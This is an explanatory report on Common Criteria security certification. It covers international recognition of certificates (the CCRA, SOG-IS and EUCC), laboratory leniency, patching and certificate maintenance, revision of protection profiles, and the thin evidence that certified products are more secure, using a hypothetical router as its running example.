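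Britain tried another model for Huawei, a Chinese company whose equipment was used in many British telephone networks. Huawei owned the centre that examined the equipment, and a board that included government members oversaw it. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) reported that Ernst & Young had carried out the seventh independent audit of whether the centre could operate independently of Huawei, and had made four observations. The board was satisfied that the arrangements had worked robustly in 2020. An audit of independence does not measure how well the centre finds flaws, and it would be hard to set up a dedicated centre and board for every vendor when hundreds of products are certified each year.

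### The evidence for leniency

Vendors plausibly shop for easy laboratories, but proponents of this argument rely on incentives, individual cases and second-hand complaints, and do not compare laboratories. Moore states in *Economics*, a set of university lecture slides, that payment by the vendor leads to "test-shopping", but gives no figures. According to FCW's *GAO* (2006), the 2006 US audit criticized NIAP for lacking evidence that certification improved security, so the scheme's defenders had no measurements either.

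Missed flaws alone do not show whether a laboratory was lenient. The laboratories that passed Infineon's library may have been lenient, or they may have searched honestly and failed to find the flaw. NIAP's director complained of differing results under the EALs, but he attributed them to what each laboratory chose to measure, so they do not prove leniency either.

The closest measurement comes from website seals, which companies buy to reassure visitors. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2006) compared certified sites with others, using data on which sites distributed spam or malicious software. By Moore's summary, 5.4 percent of sites with a seal from the company TRUSTe did so, compared with 2.5 percent of all sites. Untrustworthy sites had apparently found TRUSTe's seal worth buying. A competing seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements and appeared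 to offer visitors some limited value.

No government reviewed those seals, and they took far less effort than a Common Criteria evaluation, so the figures cannot be applied to security laboratories. A direct test would be to give several laboratories the same product with the same planted flaws, without telling them, and count how many flaws each one finds. Certification bodies are well placed to run this test because they license the laboratories and already see their confidential reports.

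## How governments recognize one another's certificates

When a government accepts a foreign certificate for the H40, it relies on a laboratory it did not license and a certification body it does not supervise. The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) sets the terms for accepting such certificates. It began on 23 May 2000 with members from 13 countries, including the United States, Canada, Australia, Britain, France and Germany. Common Criteria (2000), the founding text, states that the members wanted certified products to be "procured or used without the need for further evaluation".

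The members replaced that text in 2014. They kept the rules on membership, supervision and withdrawal but changed how much of a certificate other members recognize.

### The terms of the arrangement

Only government bodies can join. A *certificate-authorizing* participant vouches for a certification body in its own country, and the other members accept the certificates that body issues. A *certificate-consuming* participant accepts certificates without issuing any. Members recognize a certificate if they have approved the certification body and the laboratory it supervised used the agreed criteria and methodology.

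Every existing member must consent before a new one joins. A country that wants to issue certificates must also go through *shadow certification*, in which experts from established schemes follow its certification body through real cases. All the members must then agree again. Ukraine joined as a consumer in June 2025 and is working towards issuing certificates. ICTIP, a Ukrainian institute helping to build the national scheme, reports that one condition is taking part in the CCRA's governing bodies. ICTIP staff attended the April 2026 meetings in Tokyo.

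After admission, other members reassess each certification body at least every five years. At its 2024 rate of 74 products a year, France would certify about 370 products between assessments five years apart.

The CCRA has no legal force. Members agreed not to try to enforce it in any court, and any member can leave by notifying the others in writing. A member that refuses a certificate breaks no treaty, although GS Times' *India Assumes Chair of Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB)* (2026) calls the CCRA a treaty framework. If two members disagree, they negotiate and then go to the Management Committee, where every member has a seat. If that fails, a member can stop recognizing the disputed certificates and tell the committee. Recognition is not a warranty, so a government that accepts a faulty certificate has no claim against the government that issued it.

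Members can refuse a certificate if accepting it would conflict with their own laws, or if the product would be used in a system that protects classified information. The second kind of refusal covers only that use, so a ministry could accept the H40 for its public offices and reject it for the network that carries secret cables. This exception matters because some of the buyers most strictly required to use certified products, such as US agencies under Policy No. 11, are buying for classified systems. The founders expected governments to handle some sensitive systems through separate agreements.

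Security agencies would probably not have signed a binding agreement, since it could have forced them to trust a product they had doubts about. But the looser terms they accepted leave supervision to the members, each of which pays its own costs. An encyclopedia article, *IEC 15408*, mentions concern that no permanently staffed body monitors compliance. Amendments need unanimity, so a single member can block stricter rules.

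### Why recognition stops at EAL2

Under the 2000 arrangement, members recognized evaluations up to EAL4. The 2014 version has two limits, depending on whether the product was evaluated against a collaborative Protection Profile (cPP):

- With a cPP, members recognize the assurance components that the profile requires, which can go up to EAL4. The evaluation has to use the profile strictly as intended.
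- Without a cPP, they recognize components up to EAL2, plus procedures for handling reported flaws.

Members ratified the revised Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) on 8 September 2014, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by the German certification body, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). They still recognize certificates issued under the old terms before that date.

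Governments seem to have lowered the limit mainly because they could not be sure a deep evaluation meant the same thing in each country. The founders had acknowledged in 2000 that no criteria could cover every case and that evaluators would need "expert professional judgement". Evaluators need much more of it at EAL4, where they decide which source code to read and which parts look doubtful, than at EAL2. Two honest laboratories can therefore reach different results, which was also the NIAP director's complaint about the levels.

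The members announced their plans in a "vision statement" at a conference in Paris in September 2012. Helmut Kurth criticized it in atsec's *One year after the Vision Statement* (2013). He expected cPPs and a new arrangement to fail, though he did not object to either. He thought the criteria were too weak a foundation, and that the members had not specified what skills schemes and laboratories needed or how to supervise them so that their results would be comparable.

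Kurth had spent 18 months helping to write a shared profile for operating systems. The participants agreed fairly easily on what an operating system should do, but found it "hard to impossible" to agree on how to examine one. They discussed whether the evaluator of an open-source product could look at its source code, which anyone can download. One scheme's first reaction was that this would make evaluations no longer comparable.

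That answer has a logic, though it sounds absurd. If one laboratory reads the code and another doesn't, their verdicts are based on different work. The easiest way for a government to get identical results from every laboratory is to limit them all to tests that anyone can repeat, but then no laboratory makes full use of its best evaluators. Kurth had more reason than most to mind this, because he worked in a business that sells deep evaluations.

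He also pointed out that the international portal listed 119 Protection Profiles in August 2013, none of them a cPP. He was too pessimistic about this, because technical communities have since published cPPs for network devices, firewalls, disk encryption, databases, printers and dedicated security components, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. The list is still short, and a product that no cPP covers is recognized only up to EAL2.

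The lower limit affects some members more than others. It has almost no effect on the United States, because US profiles mostly require components similar to EAL1. France issued more than half of its 2024 certificates at EAL5, and the CCRA does not cover most of the extra work behind them.

### A French smartcard goes abroad

According to sec-certs, IN Smart Identity France obtained an EAL5+ certificate in May 2026 for a smartcard application that creates electronic signatures. For this example, we assume that ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency, issued the certificate and the company now offers the card to four buyers.

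| Buyer | What the buyer's government recognizes |
|---|---|
| German ministry | The whole evaluation, because the certificate falls under the EU's own scheme |
| Japanese ministry | The components that belong to EAL2 |
| US agency equipping a national security system | The components that belong to EAL2, but the agency must also buy from NIAP's list |
| Brazilian ministry | Nothing, because Brazil is not a CCRA member |

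EAL5 assumes an attacker with at least moderate attack potential, while EAL2 assumes only basic attack potential. So, based on the same laboratory report on the same card, the Japanese government has agreed to accept that the card resists a weak attacker, while the German government accepts that it resists a much stronger one.

The CCRA only covers what governments must accept from each other, so the Japanese ministry can still read the public certification report and decide to trust the deeper evaluation. But if a Japanese rule required an EAL5 certificate, the CCRA would not oblige anyone to accept the French one, and the company might have to pay for another evaluation.

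In the United States, the obstacle is instead a purchasing rule. NIAP lists a product evaluated abroad only if the evaluation followed a profile that NIAP accepts. A higher assurance level does not make up for a missing profile. The United States can therefore honour the CCRA in full and still keep the card off the list its agencies must buy from.

### Europe's deeper agreement

European governments had a separate arrangement for products like this card, called SOG-IS after the group of senior officials who set it up. SOG-IS (1999) let a government refuse a certificate for a particular use if its own rules required it to, much as the CCRA did a year later.

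Version 3.0 of the SOG-IS agreement (2010) took a narrower approach to making results comparable by introducing *technical domains*, which are specific kinds of product. Members recognized each other's certificates up to EAL4. They recognized higher levels only for products in a technical domain, and only from certification bodies that had shown they could handle them. According to BSI, the first bodies to qualify for smartcards and similar devices were those of Germany, France, Britain and the Netherlands. The members later added a domain for hardware with a protective enclosure.

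A government therefore had to trust only four certifiers with one type of product, rather than every member with every difficult evaluation, and the laboratories those certifiers supervised shared a list of attack methods. This is probably a large part of why deep recognition lasted in Europe while CCRA members scaled it back. Shared mistakes were still possible, as the repeated evaluations of Infineon's library showed.

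ENISA counted 17 EU member states that used the SOG-IS framework. The EU has replaced the SOG-IS agreement with a law. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482*, adopted on 31 January 2024, created the EUCC certification scheme, which vendors could use from 27 February 2025. National schemes had about another year to finish projects already under way, and atsec reports that they lost the power to issue new certificates at the start of March 2026. Certification under the EUCC remains voluntary, although other laws can require it.

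An EUCC certificate's assurance level is "substantial" if the vulnerability analysis was at VAN.1 or VAN.2, and "high" if it was at VAN.3, VAN.4 or VAN.5. The French card is therefore at the "high" level. Vendors of some categories of product must use a Protection Profile named in the regulation. ENISA explains that other vendors can write their own Security Target without a profile, which the United States no longer allows.

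### Commercial certifiers and the CCRA

The Commission's draft of the regulation said that member states "should end their participation in the CCRA in the areas covered", according to an industry response by Eurosmart (2023). Eurosmart marked this passage as a critical issue and complained that vendors would have no period in which they could get certificates under both the new scheme and the national ones. European vendors who sold worldwide risked having certificates that no longer counted in Japan, Canada or the United States.

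EU countries did not break from the CCRA. Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA* still lists seven of them as certificate issuers and nine more as consumers. But the EU and CCRA systems admit certifiers in incompatible ways.

Under the CCRA, a government sponsors a certification body, the other members watch it work, and all of them must approve it. Under the EUCC, a company can become a certification body by obtaining accreditation, though for the "high" level it also needs authorization from its national cybersecurity authority. Governments outside the EU have no vote on accreditation or authorization, and one country can have several certification bodies. If the CCRA had accepted every EUCC certificate, Japan would have had to rely on companies that no Japanese official had assessed.

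The founders of the CCRA wrote that recognizing foreign certificates "involves decisions and commitments that are specific to government". A company cannot make those commitments for its country. Private ownership alone was not the obstacle, since the founders had accepted that nongovernmental bodies could do trustworthy work, and the Netherlands already combined private certifiers with public oversight.

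A cautious government would also want to look more closely at some commercial arrangements. atsec now has a certification company as well as laboratories, and by early 2026 the certifier had approved two of the group's laboratories, in Sweden and Germany, to work with it. The laboratories still needed accreditation and authorization from their own countries, but the certifier that reviews their reports belongs to the same group and shares its commercial interests.

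The CCRA's Management Committee dealt with the conflict in a procedure dated 19 March 2025. If a public certification body that already belongs to the CCRA issues an EUCC certificate, the other members recognize it as before. If a private body issues the certificate, a government authority must also oversee that particular certification, either during the work or at the end.

Suppose Halden takes the H40 to a private certifier in Sweden. The router's EUCC certificate is valid throughout the EU as soon as the certifier issues it. To sell the router in Canada on the same evaluation, Halden also needs the Swedish authorities to oversee the certification. The certificate can then carry the CCRA mark. atsec expects to work this way with CSEC, the Swedish government's certification body.

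The value of the extra oversight depends on when it takes place. An official who follows the evaluation can ask why the laboratory stopped pursuing a possible attack, while one who joins at the end sees mainly the record that the laboratory and certifier have already agreed on. The procedure allows either, so the check could be more thorough in some countries than in others.

ENISA describes the procedure as a short-term solution, because full mutual recognition between the EU and the CCRA does not exist yet. The 16 EU countries in the CCRA still accept certificates from Canada or Japan under the old arrangement. But a Canadian certificate does not become an EUCC certificate, so it would not satisfy a European buyer who asks for one.

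### Britain stops issuing certificates

On 1 October 2019 Britain stopped issuing certificates. It had helped write the Common Criteria, and its certifiers had been among the four that SOG-IS first trusted with smartcards. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that ran the scheme, explained why in a notice on the CCRA's website. It argued that good security also depends on how vendors develop products, how organizations design their systems, whether they know what is happening on their networks and how fast they respond to threats. Evaluating individual products could play a part, but the NCSC thought its relevance was "diminishing" for Britain. Few British buyers or developers wanted certificates, and running a scheme was no longer a good use of the NCSC's resources.

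Britain still recognizes other members' certificates and said it would keep helping to write cPPs for technologies it cares about. The NCSC did not say that certificates were unreliable, so its decision is evidence only that a capable security agency found certification a poor use of its own staff, not that certification does not work. New Zealand made a similar change, effective in October 2021, to reflect its small share of the work in its joint scheme with Australia.

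The CCRA grew from 28 members in June 2017 to 36 in August 2025, when Cyprus joined. The portal still listed 36 in September 2026. GS Times gives a total of 38, but the portal is the better source because it lists every member by name.

Membership growth is weaker evidence of demand for certification than the total suggests. All eight new members joined as consumers, and only Poland has since started issuing certificates. The number of issuing schemes was 18 in both January 2019 and September 2026, with Poland and Qatar replacing Britain and New Zealand. Joining as a consumer is cheap because a country can use other countries' evaluations without paying for a certification body. Half the members still do the work of supervising laboratories.

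China, Russia and Brazil are not members of the CCRA. Their vendors can still obtain recognized certificates through a member's scheme, as the Chinese manufacturer Hikvision did in Norway. But those three governments have not committed to accepting CCRA members' certificates in return.

### Has recognition ended duplicate testing?

In BSI's *International recognition of IT security certificates*, the German agency says that the recognition agreements avoid multiple certification of the same product. For some products this is clearly true. atsec completed more than 238 evaluations under three European schemes over about 25 years, and 52 of the products reached NIAP's list in the United States:

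| Scheme | atsec's evaluations | Products on NIAP's list |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | More than 122 | 4 |
| Sweden | More than 91 | 33 |
| Italy | More than 23 | 15 |

The vendors of those 52 products reached American government buyers without paying for a separate US evaluation, which is a substantial saving.

Not all of the other evaluations were failures of recognition. Some date from before the United States required profiles, and many vendors may never have wanted to sell to American agencies. The differences between the schemes probably also reflect which customers chose them, since a vendor aiming at the US market would pick a profile that NIAP accepts from the start. atsec's figures do not show how many products went through two evaluations, which is the count needed to measure duplication directly.

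Some duplication is likely. Corsec's *The EUCC & It’s Effect on Common Criteria Strategies* notes that each national scheme could set its own rules within the common framework, and one result was the American decision to certify only against Protection Profiles. Vendors still find the differences troublesome. The programme of the 2026 ICCC, the annual Common Criteria conference, included a talk by a Hewlett Packard Enterprise manager on "the Fragmented Certification Landscape" and a panel on mutual recognition, subtitled "Is It Getting Any Better?" and led by a former NIAP director.

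The US certificate for Halden's H40 router follows the cPP for network devices, so every other CCRA member should recognize it in full, and a customer who needs only that profile can buy the router without another test. But the customer who asked for EAL4 wants design documents and source code examined. The US evaluation did not include these, so Halden has to pay for a second evaluation to sell to that customer. Halden wrote the second Security Target without a profile, so the EAL4 certificate will not get the router onto NIAP's list, and other CCRA members will recognize that certificate only up to EAL2.

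Some of that second evaluation covers things that nobody had examined before. The rest repeats earlier work, such as testing the encrypted channel and the lockout. The CCRA's founders wanted to eliminate this duplication, but they could do so only where governments ask for the same evidence. The United States asks for different evidence from the countries that still grade by EAL.

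## How certificates and criteria keep up with change

By the time Halden gets its EAL4 certificate, it will probably be selling a later version of the H40's firmware. Vendors keep changing their products during and after a laboratory's evaluation. The criteria also become outdated, though more slowly.

### From release to certificate

In 2006 Daniel Kent, who directed systems engineering for Cisco's US federal sales, told FCW that certification should take six months at most. He said it commonly took 10 to 18 months, and that a product could be obsolete before it was certified. Helmut Kurth, who ran atsec's laboratory, replied that testing could take as little as two to four weeks if the laboratory worked alongside the vendor's developers.

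Twenty years later, there are still few public figures on how long evaluations take, but anyone can compare a product's certificate date with its release date. The certificate dates below come from atsec's list of completed projects, and the release dates come from the vendors.

| Product | Released | Certified | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple iOS 9 | September 2015 | January 2016 | 4 |
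| Apple iOS 12 | September 2018 | March 2019 | 6 |
| Apple iOS 14 | September 2020 | September 2021 | 12 |
| Apple iOS 17 | September 2023 | May 2025 | 20 |
| Apple iOS 18 | September 2024 | December 2025 | 15 |
| Apple macOS 15 | September 2024 | February 2026 | 17 |
| Apple macOS 26 | September 2025 | July 2026 | 10 |
| SUSE Linux Enterprise Server 15 SP4 | June 2022 | February 2026 | 44 |
| SUSE Linux Enterprise Server 15 SP7 | June 2025 | February 2026 | 8 |

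iOS 17 received its certificate eight months after iOS 18 came out, but macOS 26 received its certificate before Apple's usual autumn release of a successor.

These gaps do not measure how long the evaluations took, because atsec's list does not show when each vendor hired the laboratory. The two SUSE products got their certificates on the same day, although SUSE had released them three years apart, so testing probably did not take up most of SP4's 44 months. SUSE may have started late, or customers who still ran the old version may have asked for a certificate. Apple's longer gaps could also reflect later starts or more demanding profiles.

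*Common Criteria in 2026*, from the laboratory QIMA, advertises EAL4+ evaluations within four months, but this is a sales claim. NIAP finished evaluating two Samsung phones before they went on sale, which is better evidence that a vendor who starts early can get a certificate in time.

Starting early creates a different problem, because the product is still changing. Huynh's *A Multi Level Model for Common Criteria Certificate Maintenance* describes a NIAP workshop panel on products such as phones, which vendors update during and after evaluation. Panelists' suggestions ranged from testing only the differences to repeating the whole evaluation.

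### The patch dilemma

Suppose a researcher reports a flaw in the H40's login service a month after certification, and Halden releases firmware 6.2.1 within a week. The certificate names version 6.2. According to *What happens when a certified product changes?*, from the Common Criteria users' forum (CCUF), even an update from version 1.0 to 1.0.1 takes a product outside its certificate.

The agency can install the fix and run an uncertified version, or it can keep the certified version with a flaw that attackers now know about. This choice is half of Patel's class E9, which covers what happens after certification. Patches move at "exploit speed" and the paperwork at "scheme speed", so at any time some customers are running a patched version that the certificate doesn't cover, while others are running the certified version and are still exposed to the flaw.

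The agency should install the fix, because a small unexamined change is nearly always less risky than a known vulnerability in the login service. Keeping version 6.2 to stay certified would not preserve what the certificate promised either, since the network device profile assumes that administrators install updates regularly.

The other half of class E9 concerns settings. An administrator enables an old cipher suite for one outdated client, or turns on a troubleshooting option and forgets about it. The router gives no warning that it has left its evaluated configuration, and no one is responsible for checking. Patel blames the certification model for both problems, because a certificate covers one version in one configuration, and the version and configuration start to change once the product is in use. A vendor can still reduce these problems by keeping security fixes away from the evaluated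 functions where possible, and by stating in the setup guide which kinds of update preserve the evaluated configuration.

### Extending a certificate to a new version

The oldest remedy is *assurance continuity*, a procedure for extending a certificate to a changed version without a full new evaluation. CCRA's *Assurance Continuity* (2004) set the first common rules. The steps below follow *Assurance Continuity* (2021) by the CCDB, the CCRA's development board. CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025) bases the Swedish procedure on a newer version from February 2024.

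1. Halden makes the change and tests that the rest of the firmware still works.
2. Halden writes an Impact Analysis Report. It describes each change, lists the evaluation documents that the change affects, and argues that the effect on assurance is minor.
3. The certification body that issued the original certificate reads the report and decides whether it agrees.
4. If the change is minor, the certification body adds version 6.2.1 to the certificate's entry and publishes a short maintenance report. The laboratory takes part only if Halden has also changed its development environment, for instance by moving to a new site.
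5. If the change is major, the laboratory re-evaluates the router, reusing as many earlier results as it can, and the certification body issues a new certificate.

For a minor change, the certification body relies mainly on the vendor's own analysis. CCDB acknowledges this by listing "an appropriate level of trust in the developer" among its assumptions.

A maintenance report from CCEVS, the US scheme, shows what a minor change can look like. The vendor ISC had added an option to its product at customers' request. With the option switched off, the product left its certified mode and accepted certificate requests signed with algorithms such as SHA-1, which is outdated. ISC rated the impact as minor because the change did not affect any security functions, and the scheme approved the report. The rating seems correct under the rules, but the update also gave customers an easy way to leave the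 certified mode, which is the kind of drift Patel describes.

CCDB warns that maintenance also gives no assurance against vulnerabilities or attack methods discovered since the original certificate. The nearly 30 maintenance reviews of Infineon's flawed library were not designed to look for such a flaw.

To account for new attacks, the laboratory can repeat the vulnerability analysis on the unchanged product using current attack methods, which is called *re-assessment*. The vendor decides whether to publish the result. IPA, which runs Japan's scheme, extends the certificate only if the result is positive and the applicant chose publication. Buyers may therefore never hear about a negative result.

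Assurance continuity saves vendors from repeating whole evaluations for small changes, but it has not solved the patch dilemma, because Halden still has to write a report and wait for an answer while attackers already know about the flaw.

### What the expiry date means

Certificates used to last indefinitely unless the certification body withdrew them. According to Common Criteria, the CCRA's development board decided in 2017 to keep them on the international list for five years, and older ones moved to an archive from June 2019.

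CCDB's *Certificate validity* (2021) states that certificates are technically valid only "at their time of issuance", because nobody can predict new attack methods. The five-year validity period is an administrative one that balances the needs of certification bodies and businesses, not an estimate of how long a product will resist attack. A positive re-assessment extends the period by another five years.

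Schemes can set shorter periods. In sec-certs, the US certificate for Juniper's switches runs from June 2026 to June 2028, while French certificates issued under the EUCC at about the same time run until 2031. The shorter US period means a vendor must return for certification sooner, but two years is still a long time to run a network device with a known flaw.

Another US rule concerns patching more directly. NIAP does not accept products that their vendor no longer supports, even if only a component inside the TOE boundary has reached the end of support, and it removes such products from its list. atsec's *Crucial Updates to Vulnerability Mitigation* explains that a listed product needs active support with regular updates. Buyers can therefore expect the vendor of a listed product to still be fixing flaws, which an expiry date alone does not establish.

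### Patching first and certifying afterwards

Under the EU regulation on the EUCC, a vendor's duties continue after certification. The vendor must have a way to receive vulnerability reports and must analyse how each vulnerability affects the certified product. If the product may no longer conform, the vendor must tell the certification body and propose a remedy.

A vendor whose component is part of other certified products must also warn the holders of those certificates. Estonia received no such warning about the ROCA flaw in its identity cards.

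The regulation also deals with the patch dilemma itself. A vendor can have its patching procedure evaluated together with the product. What happens next depends on the patch:

- If the patch affects only functions outside the TOE, the vendor reports it and the certificate stays as it is.
- If it makes a minor change of a kind agreed in advance, the vendor sends it to the laboratory for review.
- If it fixes a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects, the vendor can distribute it at once while the laboratory re-evaluates the product.

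In each case the vendor has five working days to notify the laboratory or the certification body. Halden could therefore send out firmware 6.2.1 immediately without breaking the scheme's rules. The agency would still run a version whose re-evaluation was incomplete, but that would be expected under the scheme.

All of this depends on distinguishing minor changes from major ones. In both 2004 and 2021, the CCRA's rules assumed that certification bodies had some consistent way to do this. The EU has tried to provide one. According to ENISA's *EUCC Certification Scheme*, an amendment of 8 December 2025 covers definitions and assurance continuity, and a separate guideline gives practical examples. The amendment's recitals, reproduced by Europalov, call a definition of major and minor changes "essential" to keeping certified products reliable.

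ISO/IEC TS 9569, an international specification published in 2023, extends the Common Criteria to cover patch management. The laboratory examines how the vendor develops and releases patches, and how the product installs them. If both are sound, the certification body has a reason to accept later patches with less work. At the September 2026 ICCC, a certifier from BSI and the head of a German laboratory were due to report on using the method in practice. So people are using it, but there are no public figures on how much time it saves.

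Both approaches shift some trust from a tested version to the vendor's process. Patel discusses a more radical form, in which the laboratory would certify the process that produces new versions and test only samples of them. This would suit a vendor that releases software every week. But a vendor with a good process can still release a bad patch, and buyers would no longer know that anyone had tested the version they use.

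### Shorter evaluations

Germany has tried to issue first certificates faster. BSI runs a *fixed-time certification* programme, which gives the laboratory a set amount of time for the evaluation. EN 17640, a European standard from 2022, describes a method for such schemes. As summarized in iTeh's *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), it defines the skills evaluators need and estimates the work for each task, so that schemes can plan the time.

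When the evaluation time is fixed, the vendor knows roughly what it will pay and when it will get an answer, which would have met much of Kent's complaint. The drawback is that the laboratory has to stop looking for flaws when the time runs out, though ordinary evaluations also have budgets. BSI's fixed-time certificates are not Common Criteria certificates, so the CCRA does not oblige other governments to accept them. They also do little for a product that changes the week after certification, except that a short evaluation is cheaper to repeat than a long one.

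### Products without a version

Halden's customers can at least look up which firmware they have, but customers of an online database service cannot choose a version. The provider runs one system for everybody and may change it daily, and customers have no device to set up according to a guide.

A working group on cloud evaluations became an official technical community in October 2023. It published its first guidance in February 2024 and a second version in March 2025. Speakers at the 2026 ICCC were still asking how to move from certifying database software to certifying a database service.

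The difficulty comes from the definition of the TOE. The *Liaison Statement* (2026) from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, the group that maintains the standard, describes a study of products, such as cloud services, that may not fit the idea of an IT product on the customer's own premises. The group may redefine the TOE, and in March 2026 it extended the study by six months. Laboratories have advice on evaluating cloud products, but the standard does not yet specify what they should certify when a product has no stable version.

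### Editions of the standard

The standard itself has changed in a few large steps:

| Edition | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Version 2.1 | August 1999 | Matched the first ISO edition |
| Version 2.3 | 2005 | Minor revision |
| Version 3.1 | 2006 | Removed redundant evaluation work |
| Version 3.1, Revision 5 | April 2017 | Last revision of version 3.1 |
| CC:2022 | November 2022 | Five parts, exact conformance |
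| ISO fifth edition | May 2026 | Terminology and corrections |

Between editions, governments can submit change proposals to a maintenance board, according to the Common Criteria Portal's *Maintenance of the CC/CEM*. The board can also correct mistakes without issuing a new edition. It published errata for CC:2022 in February 2024, about 15 months after that edition came out.

Laboratories take years to move to a new edition. The CCRA Management Committee's *Transition Policy to CC:2022 and CEM:2022* (CCMC, 2023) allowed them to begin most new evaluations under version 3.1 until June 2024, and those using profiles that require exact conformance until December 2025. A Security Target written under the new edition can still claim conformance to an old profile until the end of 2027, five years after the new edition appeared. The overlap protects vendors halfway through an evaluation and gives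 the communities that write profiles time to update them.

The 2026 edition shows how slow even modest changes can be. Its revision began in 2023, according to ICCC's *The Day after CC/CEM 2026* (2026). ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) lists the main changes to Part 1 as updated terminology, better alignment with the evaluation methodology, more accurate rules for add-on modules, and corrections. The editors found so many inconsistent terms that WG 3 has started another project to clean up the vocabulary.

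### How a cPP is written and replaced

For most vendors, the protection profile matters more than the edition of the standard. A collaborative protection profile (cPP) usually starts with a few governments. For databases, the Swedish and German certification bodies wrote a short document called the Essential Security Requirements and published it for comment in October 2016. Other governments can publish position statements on such a document, as Australia, Britain, Germany and Sweden did for USB storage devices.

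An international technical community then turns the document into a list of threats and assumptions, and later into full requirements and tests. Anyone can comment on its drafts. The community for printers published its first draft in September 2021 and a second in December, held a final review in August 2022, and released the profile that October. The drive encryption community now takes comments through the software-sharing site GitHub, and gave people three weeks to comment on its 2025 draft.

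The same process has produced very different results, as the announcements from Common Criteria and the version histories of the profiles show:

| Subject of the cPP | First version | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Network devices | February 2015 | New versions in 2017, 2018, 2020, April 2023 and November 2025 |
| Drive encryption | February 2015 | Version 2.0 in September 2016, draft of 3.0 in November 2025 |
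| Databases | June 2020 | Community discussing an update in September 2026 |
| Dedicated security components | September 2020 | Drafts of version 2.0 in 2024 |
| Printers | October 2022 | Version 1.1 in December 2025 |
| USB storage devices | Preliminary draft in August 2015 | No finished version announced by December 2025 |
| Application software | Draft in June 2021 | No finished version announced by December 2025 |

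A new version does not always replace the old one immediately. The ND iTC released version 3.0 of the network device documents in April 2023, but the previous generation stayed in place until the corrected version replaced it that December.

### Fixing a profile between versions

Evaluators find problems in a profile when they apply it to a real product, and a vendor mid-evaluation cannot wait two years for the next version. In the United States, the laboratory sends its question to NIAP, where a technical rapid response team considers it. If the problem is in the profile, NIAP publishes a *technical decision* that changes or clarifies the requirement, and laboratories apply it in later evaluations.

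Patel gives the example of erasing cryptographic keys. Profiles require a product to destroy a key it no longer needs, typically by overwriting it. But flash memory wears out if a device keeps writing to the same place, so the memory's controller spreads writes across the chip. When software tries to overwrite a key, an old copy may remain elsewhere on the chip. A vendor could follow the requirement and still be unable to show that no copy had survived. NIAP issued one decision on the problem in 2015 and another, for network devices, in 2016.

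These decisions eventually become part of the profile. In April 2026, for example, NIAP incorporated its team's answers into version 2.0 of its *Protection Profile for General-Purpose Computing Platforms* (2026). Until the decisions are incorporated, a vendor has to read the profile together with all of them. Other countries may also apply the same profile without the American corrections. That risk is lower for network devices, because the international community has its own interpretation team and NIAP adopts its answers.

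### Where international agreement caused the delay

The clearest case is the CCRA itself. By September 2013 its members had agreed in principle on the text that lowered the recognition limit, but they ratified it only in September 2014. The text hardly changed in between, but each of the 26 governments had to complete its own legal review. In May 2014 the chair reported that all but a few had finished. Every member had to sign, so ratification had to wait for the slowest reviews. A three-year transition followed.

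The expiry rule may be another case. Certificates began to expire in June 2019, but the members did not approve a final common procedure for extending them until September 2021. It is unclear whether disagreement or the amount of drafting caused the delay.

Part of the difficulty with the 2026 edition was coordination between ISO and the CCRA. WG 3 wanted all the parts to appear together, so finished parts had to wait for the others. ISO and the CCRA also had to discuss the copyright wording, and that question went to WG 3's parent committee.

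International drafting is not always slow, though. The network device community has published six versions of its profile in less than eleven years. NIAP, which didn't need other governments' agreement to write its profile for computing platforms, has published versions at roughly the same pace, in February 2022, December 2024 and April 2026. Network devices are among the most frequently certified products, so many vendors and laboratories have a reason to keep that profile current.

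More of the unfinished profiles probably stalled because of weak demand for an international version than because of the need for unanimity. Vendors of application software could already use a national profile, so they had less reason to spend years negotiating an international one. The database profile was finished, but it took almost four years from the first requirements, and few people are available to do the work because there are few database vendors.

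Governments could also make changes without waiting for the standard. The United States was already using exact conformance when the CCRA began a trial of it in July 2017, five years before it entered the standard. The European Commission can amend the EUCC without the consent of every member state, and did so in December 2024 and December 2025.

International agreement also cannot explain the longest waits for Apple's products, because NIAP certified iOS 17 and macOS 15 under its own scheme and no other government had to approve the certificates.

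## Whether certified products are more secure

Nobody has properly measured whether certified products are harder to break into than uncertified ones, even after more than 25 years of certificates. An agency that insists on a certified router presumably expects it to be more secure. Auditors have asked agencies and vendors for their opinions, and researchers have counted publicly known flaws in certified products, but none of them compared certified products with similar uncertified ones.

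### What a fair test would need

Testing whether certification made the H40 safer would require comparing it with an uncertified router that has similar features and customers. Such routers are hard to find because vendors who sell to governments mostly have to get certified. An uncertified release of the H40 would be a poor substitute, since it would contain many of the fixes that the laboratory had prompted.

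They would also need to know what Halden fixed during the evaluation. Outsiders rarely learn of such fixes, so public data omit the main benefit of an evaluation.

Finally, people would have to search both routers equally hard for vulnerabilities afterwards. A router on thousands of networks attracts researchers and criminals, who find its flaws, but if a router sold only 200 units, its code could be just as bad and still have no reported vulnerabilities.

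### What the auditors found in 2006

*Information Assurance* (2006) is an audit of NIAP by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for the US Congress. Between May 2005 and February 2006, the auditors surveyed 24 federal agencies and interviewed vendors, laboratories, industry groups and officials. All 24 agencies answered, but only 18 had bought NIAP-evaluated products. The auditors reviewed supporting documents but did not verify the answers, and they chose market-leading vendors to interview. They therefore collected informed opinions and did not measure security.

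Fifteen of the 18 buyers reported benefits. Eleven said the availability of evaluated products helped them decide what to buy, nine valued the documentation, and one mentioned standardization. Fewer break-ins was not among the benefits listed. Ten of the 18 complained that the products on NIAP's list were not the latest versions.

The evidence from the testing process was more encouraging. NIAP officials told GAO that evaluators found software flaws in nearly every product, and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. Six of the seven vendors GAO visited said evaluations had improved how they developed products. One laboratory found mistakes in the documentation of all 90 products it had evaluated.

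But a vendor could get its certificate by removing a flawed feature from the evaluation instead of fixing it, and still sell the product with the flaw.

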